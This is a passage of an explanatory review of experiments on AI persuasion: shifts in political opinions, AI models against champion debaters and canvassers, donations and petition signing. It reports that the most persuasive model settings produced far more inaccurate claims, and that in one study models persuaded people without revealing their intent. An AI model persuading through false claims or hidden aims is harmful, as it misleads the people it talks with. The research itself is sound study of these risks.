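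## How is AI persuasion measured, and how much does it shift opinions?

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how far conversations with AI models move people's political opinions. In one, British adults moved about nine points towards the position the model defended, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, American voters moved two or three points towards a presidential candidate, and Canadian and Polish voters moved considerably more.

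### The standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) used what is now the standard design. Each participant is given a political stance, for example on immigration or public-sector pay, rates their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explains their view in writing. The treatment group then chats by text with a language model instructed to persuade them, while the control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the same statements again. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

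*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes, though the two often go together. Asking people how persuasive they found the model would be simpler, but it may not show whether their attitudes changed.

To calculate the effect, Hackenburg and colleagues compare the two groups' opinions after the conversation and adjust for where people started. This amounts to

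effect = (A₁ − A₀) − c(B₁ − B₀)

A is a group's average opinion afterwards, B is its average beforehand, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the treatment and control groups. The number c measures how strongly people's first answers predict their second ones. If c is 1, the calculation is the same as in the invented ten-point example. The adjustment usually changes the estimate only slightly but makes it much more precise. If first answers account for three quarters of the variation in second answers, the adjustment halves the width of the confidence interval.

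### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The *Science* study consists of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults recruited through Prolific, so many people took part more than once. The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. The 707 stances were politically balanced. The researchers took the first ten from opinion polls and used GPT-4o to help write the rest.

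The researchers randomly varied which model a person talked to, what information the model had about that person, and which of eight prompts it received on how to persuade. The table shows how many percentage points some of these changes added to the persuasive effect, and the size of the effect without them.

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
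| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models persuaded better, but the gain from scale was modest. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power added an estimated 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The gain was 1.8 points among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models it was 0.3 and could easily have been zero, probably because each company does its post-training differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. On the overall trend, a hundredfold increase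 in computing power would add only 3.2 points, no more than OpenAI gained by changing GPT-4o's post-training. OpenAI doesn't publish its methods, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training made the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They first had open models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, a method called supervised fine-tuning. This added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

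In the study's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people with modest resources could build a model as persuasive as a leading commercial one from the year before. The study's headline figure, that post-training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, presumably comes from this result. For commercial models, the same method added only about 6%. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* also lists supervised fine-tuning among the methods behind the 51%, although supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect.

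The most persuasive prompt told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic prompt: moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length first). These techniques may still work for human canvassers, since the study tested them only with language models.

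Personalisation also had little effect. Some models received the participant's first rating and written explanation, and in the later experiments they also received details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than one point. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about campaigns using personal data to tailor messages to each voter, although even half a point can matter in a close election.

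To estimate how far a determined campaigner could shift opinions by combining all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to predict each conversation's effect from its settings, then picked the 500 with the largest predicted effects. The model did not use a conversation's own result to predict its effect, so the researchers were not just selecting lucky outcomes. The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the stance.

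### Voters in three countries

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can also change opinions about real candidates. It appeared in *Nature* at the same time as the *Science* study, and some researchers worked on both.

In a US experiment between late August and early November 2024, 2,306 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the paper on the experiment, report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points out of 100. Conversations about policy shifted support more than those about the candidates' personal qualities, and the candidate's opponents moved further than supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*,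 report that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes.

One referee pointed out that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has not changed their vote. In their published reply, Lin and colleagues cited a separate question that asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump was 1.4 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump model.

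A smaller experiment, with 501 people in Massachusetts, measured opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The models moved those opinions by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group, according to a referee's summary of a draft.

Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes a Canadian experiment in which models argued for either the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. Among people who initially preferred the other side, stated votes shifted by about 10 percentage points, or roughly one opponent in ten. Results were similar in Poland, where models argued for the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or his opponent Karol Nawrocki in the 2025 presidential election. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the three models used in Canada or between the two used in Poland.

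In the Polish study, some models were given no instructions on how to persuade, and others had to avoid personalising their arguments. Neither change made a significant difference, but the study was too small to detect modest effects reliably. Removing the instructions changed the persuasive effect by −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.3 to 2.7, so good instructions might still matter a fair amount.

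### Why the results range from 2 points to 26

One reason is the comparison. Measured against people who had no persuasive conversation, GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points in the first *Science* experiment. But people who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, so the conversation added just 2.9. With GPT-4.5, the message achieved 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. (The paper describes the first gain as 41%, but its own figures give 48%. The second is 52%.)

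Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues see their own result as a sharp contrast, but the Argyle study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison also doesn't prove that the back-and-forth itself helps, because nine minutes of conversation can contain far more arguments than 200 words.

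The American experiment compared a pro-Harris model with a pro-Trump model. The share of participants who chose Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after conversations with the pro-Harris model than after conversations with the pro-Trump one. This is good evidence that the models persuaded people, but the difference combines the effects of both models, so a campaign using only one should expect a smaller shift.

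How much a model shifts opinions also depends on the topic. Most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, which Lin and colleagues suggest left little for the models to add. Many people in Massachusetts had presumably thought much less about psychedelics. For the first *Science* experiment, the researchers chose stances with moderate public support so that opinions could move in either direction. The experiment therefore didn't measure how far a model could move people on questions where nearly everyone already agrees.

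Finally, the average depends on whose opinions it includes. Someone who already rates their support for a policy at 95 out of 100 can move up by only five points. In the *Science* study, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants but 15.2 for those who initially disagreed. Researchers can reasonably report opponents separately if they have a comparison group. Without one, they would count some ordinary fluctuation as persuasion, since a person who carelessly chose 5 the first time will probably choose a higher number the second time.

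Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparable figure for AI models is the shift of 1.4 to 2.1 points in Americans' stated votes. Comparing advertising with the 16 or 26 points that optimised models achieved on a scale of agreement would exaggerate how much better models are than older campaign methods. Lin and colleagues write that their effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the United States.

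### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why the prompt that asked for facts worked so well, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o identify every checkable claim in the conversations, which came to 466,769. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models.

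This doesn't quite prove that claims change minds, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model write longer or more serious replies. Lin and colleagues told some of the models in their Canadian and Polish experiments not to use facts, which made them significantly less persuasive. But one referee objected that the instructions also ruled out critical thinking and rational argument, and called them "extremely lobotomizing". The result shows that models are less persuasive when they can't argue, but not how much of the difference is due to facts and how much to reasoning.

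Many of the claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and about 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also assessed 198 messages, and their ratings agreed well with the model's, with a correlation of 0.84. But all 198 messages were written by the August 2024 GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this check how well the rating model judged claims from the newer models, some of which were much less accurate.

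What made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- The facts prompt reduced the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.
- OpenAI's newer post-training, which had made GPT-4o so much more persuasive, reduced its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.
- The reward model cost the open models 2.2 points of accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

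In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. A person talking with a model using the most persuasive settings would hear about three times as many accurate claims as usual (about 16 instead of 5) and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones (about 7 instead of 1).

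The false claims may be a by-product of producing so many facts, since a model that has to give 25 in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a large open model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from all the versions they tested, where, among those that made the same number of claims, the ones with more false claims were not more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

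Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. The models arguing for the right were not more persuasive as a result. Some of the accuracy ratings involve judgement. In one conversation, the model credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with strong economic growth. The checking software marked this claim as inaccurate because much of the growth had continued a trend from the Obama years, but many readers would call the claim one-sided rather than false.

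### Does this speak well of human reason?

Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter article about the two studies, that the results are good news. The models persuaded people the way other people do, with evidence and arguments, and not with a psychological trick that bypasses our judgement, as many people fear. Moral reframing and personalisation added little or nothing. Even committed partisans listened to the other side and shifted their views a little. Stafford also expects the effects to be limited in practice, because people hear opposing arguments too and will stop trusting models that prove unreliable.

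Stafford is right that the experiments give little support to the idea of a manipulation machine. He is wrong that the models did not clearly outperform a written message, since the *Science* study found that they did. But his argument depends on people responding to evidence because it is good, and the studies show only that they respond to what looks like evidence. If participants had been good at telling true claims from false ones, less accurate models should have been less persuasive, but Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasiveness. Rand's remark that lies are no more compelling than the truth doesn't support Stafford's argument much either, because lies would have to be less compelling for persuasion to favour the truth.

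The participants were not necessarily irrational, since nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, and it is sensible to give some weight to specific facts from a source that is usually right. But they heard only one side, because a model told to defend one position will leave out most of the case against it, even if everything it says is true. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two studies, Argyle notes that people can follow the better argument only if they have reliable information about many positions.

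Stafford replies that unreliable models will lose people's trust and so become less persuasive. He compares them to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to convince everyone of whatever they like. He may well be right in the long run, but the experiments can't confirm it, because they did not follow people as they discovered that a model had misled them. In politics, many people never discover this. Someone who hears a wrong figure about the cost of a housing policy is unlikely to look it up later, and may remember only that the policy seemed expensive.

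### Do people mean what they answer?

Participants might also have changed their ratings to please the researchers. According to Nature Asia (2025), the people in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. After six minutes of polite argument, they may have felt that choosing a slightly higher number was polite or expected. A control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members don't talk to a persuasive model and so don't feel the same pressure.

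The differences between versions of the model are harder to explain by courtesy. Participants didn't know which of eight prompts their model had received, or whether a reward model was choosing its replies, yet the effects differed in consistent ways. Courtesy might add a few points to every effect, but it wouldn't obviously add more when the model cites more facts. This argument isn't decisive, though, because a very well-informed model might put more pressure on people to concede.

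Lasting effects are better evidence that opinions changed, because people have little reason to please a chatbot they talked to weeks earlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their *Science* study a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Those participants had been debriefed straight after the experiment, which may have led some of them to discount what the model had told them. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

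Over a third of the effect remained after a month. As a rough guide, GPT-4o's 9-point effect in Britain shrank to between 3 and 4 points, and the 2 to 3 points in the United States shrank to about 1. This suggests that a good part of the change was real, because almost all of it would probably have disappeared if participants had only been polite. The part that faded could have been courtesy, but people also forget arguments and hear new ones from friends and the news. Some participants may have remembered their second rating and repeated it to be consistent. Asking people to do something that takes effort, such as signing a petition, would test their sincerity better than asking for the same rating a third time.

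## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

The two political studies of December 2025 mainly compared persuasion by AI models with no persuasion. To learn whether models persuade better than people, researchers also need human persuaders who defend the same positions to the same kind of audience. The result depends on who those people are and how hard they try. Early comparisons mostly used ordinary volunteers and gave mixed results. In a much larger comparison in 2025 and 2026, AI models beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

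### Debates and a quiz

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side for ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

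The headline result, that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, applies only to GPT-4 with personal data. The figure comes from a ratio of odds, not from the share of debates GPT-4 won. The odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 1.812 times as high with this GPT-4 as with a human opponent who had no such data, and 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If we paired a person who debated this GPT-4 with one who debated a human and had the same initial opinion, the first person would end up closer to the opponent's view in 64.4% of such pairs, ignoring ties. Ties are common on a five-point scale. If a third of the pairs tied, GPT-4 would come out ahead in only 43% of all pairs, and the human in 24%.

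Without personal data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people. The article originally stated that the data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 49% (95% confidence interval: 3% lower to 128% higher). *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* likewise found no advantage in tailoring GPT-4's political messages to the reader.

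The human debaters received a fixed fee, so they had no financial reason to argue well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who did have one. 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or AI persuader who had to defend an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose that answer.

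Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so it is more informative to compare them with people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader defended the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much.

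Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question during the quiz, which would leave about four points at the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude defended the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers followed its later advice less often, but this didn't happen with human persuaders. This somewhat supports Stafford's expectation that unreliable models will lose people's trust, at least where people can spot the errors.

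The advantage also depended on the model. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 and found that it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at defending wrong answers.

Experienced debaters were harder to beat. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model had a win rate of 51.2%, though with only 100 debates, its true win rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It did better than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but no better on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

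### A stronger field of human persuaders

None of these studies compared recent models with people who were both expert and well paid. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that made this comparison, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Hackenburg was also first author on the 2025 *Science* study.

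The first three experiments followed the same before-and-after design as the *Science* study, with ten British policy positions. Participants chatted with either a human or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI models received the prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study, an instruction to provide plenty of information.

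The table shows how many more points the AI models moved opinions than each group of human persuaders did. Each pooled estimate compares one group with the AI models from all three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online, without a contest | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
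| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median); received the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed with one another for the same tiered prizes as the tournament winners. The experts' incentives included £1,000 cash bonuses. Experts could also research the issues beforehand, and some could choose their issues.

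The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points relative to the control group. The AI models moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

The canvassers did no better at arguing about policy by text than amateurs who had won an online contest. Thousands of conversations on doorsteps or in the street may not prepare someone for this task, so human expertise may also transfer poorly from one task to another.

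Hackenburg and colleagues also report that no individual human was more persuasive than the AI. The evidence for this is limited, because the 56 elite debaters had only about 18 conversations each. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the invented example at the start, 18 conversations measure a debater's effect only to within about nine points either way. Human persuaders within each group differed very little in their effects, which is a better reason to doubt that the sample included an exceptionally persuasive person. Across groups, the estimated standard deviation of persuaders' true effects was only 0.7 points.

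Trying to compete with the AI on facts does not seem to explain why the human persuaders lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. The AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than those in which people relied on facts.

### Coaching the humans, slowing the AI

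In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (These figures differ from the pooled lead of 4.6 because they compare the debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment.) Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the debaters still lost clearly. Months of coaching might do more, but the experiment did not test that.

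The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. Normally, it replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The targets for the slowed version were 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

Delaying a reply is easy, but language models are bad at writing to an exact length. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed the length they requested every day, using the formula

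new target = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

E is the target average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, the formula would give a target of (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 42 words for the remaining conversations. The slowed AI's final averages were 55 words and 92 seconds.

When the AI had to write at the coached debaters' pace, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which eliminated the 4.1-point lead it had over them when unrestricted. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from delivering much more material in the same conversation.

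The slowed AI tied with coached champions, so it would presumably still be more persuasive than most ordinary people. The experiment changed message length and reply speed together, so it can't separate their effects. Longer messages contain more arguments, but instant replies may also make the writer seem more knowledgeable or leave the reader less time to think of objections.

### More claims, true or false

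The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. People who talked with the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned were lower by a similar amount. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were only six or seven points lower, and they found it more human. This pattern fits the idea that slowing the AI reduced how informative it was more than how likeable it was.

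Cutting about two thirds of the claims reduced the effect by roughly 30%, so additional claims had diminishing returns. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This relationship is between group averages and would be much weaker for individual conversations, where the listener's personality and mood also matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between human and AI persuaders was less than 1.5 points and not significant.

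The researchers suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could persuade people a little more, a long list could be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about, or people could take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which fits the results of the two political studies. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. Whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the persuader's share of false claims (the correlation was 0.05). Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Listeners therefore can't rely on their own sense of whether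 they are talking with one of the accurate models.

Liu and colleagues offered a different explanation for Claude's lead in the quiz experiment. Claude used more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely", and this seemed to account for part of its advantage. Hackenburg's AI models used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive by a wide margin. Confident wording may help in a quiz, where the listener must choose quickly between two answers, but it doesn't explain the advantage in political conversations.

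### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with one of 18 canvassers from the firm, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

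Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but most of the difference in average donation came from larger gifts.

Claude's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but this ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. The control group had only 341 people, so the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If Claude's lead was 14.7 pence, Claude's effect could have been anywhere from just over twice to about eleven times theirs.

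It is also hard to say why Claude did better. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, from stirring emotion to helping them plan their donation. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just decided to give generously may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again. In the first three, 2,782 people rated their opinions once more, five to ten months after their conversation. The table shows the effects for these people compared with the control group.

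| Persuader | Immediately | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

By the follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk by about 85% but was still detectable, while the human effect was not. AI remained 1.5 points ahead (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, so its results deserve somewhat less confidence than the main ones.

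About 14% of the AI's effect lasted, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but this doesn't prove that AI persuasion is more durable. If the human persuaders had also retained 14%, their remaining effect would be about one point, well within the interval in the table. The AI's lasting lead may be due only to its larger initial effect. The result does count against the worry that people overwhelmed by the AI's claims might change their answers without thinking, then change them back sooner than people who talked with a slower human.

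Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The lack of a detectable later effect matters less to a charity, which keeps the first donation, than it would to a political party, which needs voters to stay persuaded until the election.

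### Persuading without finding out what the listener thinks

Good human persuaders can often work out what another person knows and wants. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this ability to understand people's behaviour through their beliefs and desires. A model that beats champion debaters might therefore seem to have a strong theory of mind.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. Learning two of the missing facts would make the target switch to A, but learning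 all four would make it choose B. A persuader who doesn't know the target's preferences or what it already knows therefore has to ask, and then reveal only the facts that lead the target to choose A.

Revealing facts at random rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. If a persuader names n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

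(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts then come up. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six facts.

The researchers compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people played the target with values assigned by the researchers, and in the third, with their own. Persuaders sometimes saw what the target knew and wanted, and sometimes had to find out. The table shows how often the persuaders succeeded.

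| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

o3 persuaded the bot no more often than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. It persuaded human targets at least as well as people did, but its lead was significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. In the role-playing experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions per game about hidden beliefs and values and still succeeded about half the time.

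People made this easier for o3 because they volunteered information and were willing to cooperate. The bot did not switch between two options that seemed equally good, while a person might accept the persuader's favourite if they lost nothing by it. The role-players still chose sensibly. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations, and the role-players' choices were never worse than the bot's and were better in 19% of games.

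Human persuaders also did little to work out what human targets were thinking. Their conversations in the role-playing experiment would almost never have persuaded the bot, even though people had done fairly well at persuading it when they had to. Persuading a cooperative person apparently requires less insight into that person than one might expect.

The study has important weaknesses. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better against the bot. Some groups were very small, and the 94% figure comes from 17 successes in 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the values from a survey. o3 might also have failed against the bot because it planned badly over several steps or handled the bot's stock replies poorly, rather than because it lacked a particular understanding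 of minds.

Even so, the study is a good reason to interpret the victory over the debaters narrowly. That victory shows that AI models can quickly write many relevant claims in defence of a position and that this works well on people who are willing to listen, but not that the models understand each listener unusually well. The difference would matter in a negotiation, for example, where the other side hides what it would accept and giving it a lot of information could reveal something it can use. Moore and colleagues also suspect that people may be more persuasive than models when the listener thinks arguments through carefully, but their experiments didn't test this.

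### Typed conversations between strangers

If AI is more persuasive mainly because it delivers more information, its lead should depend heavily on the medium. The elite debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People can speak several times faster, while an AI on the telephone can't deliver 294 words in a second. Much of its advantage might therefore disappear in a spoken conversation, where tone of voice and rapport could also help a human. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so they leave this open. They note that other studies found video only slightly more persuasive than text, but those studies don't establish how persuasive people would be against an AI that has to talk at their speed.

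Even in text, the rules slowed people down. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The ban on pasting was reasonable, because debaters might otherwise have used AI-written text. But a fundraiser who answers the same question every day would normally keep a prepared answer, and could send 300 words as quickly as a model does. A fair test of professionals at work would let them use prepared answers.

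The experiments also deliberately used persuaders who were strangers to the listeners, so AI's lead may not extend to people the listener already trusts, such as a friend or family doctor. The study did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters and canvassers.

Many listeners took part several times. AI's lead held in their first session and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on practice or on a few unusual participants. But all the listeners had signed up for online studies and agreed to a conversation for about £12 an hour, and people who would never have agreed might respond differently.

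## Does persuasion in an experiment carry over to behaviour and to real campaigns?

Opinion experiments leave out two problems that a campaign using an AI persuader would face. People who come to rate a policy more highly may still do nothing about it, and people outside a study may never start a conversation with the AI. Researchers have studied the first problem in large randomised experiments. The evidence on the second is mostly cost estimates, campaign firms' own figures and one field study with serious flaws.

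### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the welfare of pigs. (Two of the eight were replaced for the second experiment.) Most participants then chatted with an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group of about a fifth chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

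Anyone willing to sign then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The second figure is about one extra signature for every five conversations. Better models may explain part of the increase, but the petitions and most of the prompts also changed.

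In the first experiment, participants also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. The effect was weakest in the task that took the most effort, where people could click the screen up to 100 times to raise more money. Those who had talked with a persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was left out of the analysis.

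### Do the versions that change minds also get signatures?

If people signed because the AI had changed their opinion, the versions of the AI that raised support for the petitions most should also have collected the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of prompt each) and eight in the second (one for each persuasion strategy). The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first and 0.18 in the second, so there was no sign of a relationship.

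With so few versions, though, a correlation is very imprecise. A standard approximation for its 95% confidence interval, where r is the correlation and n the number of versions, is

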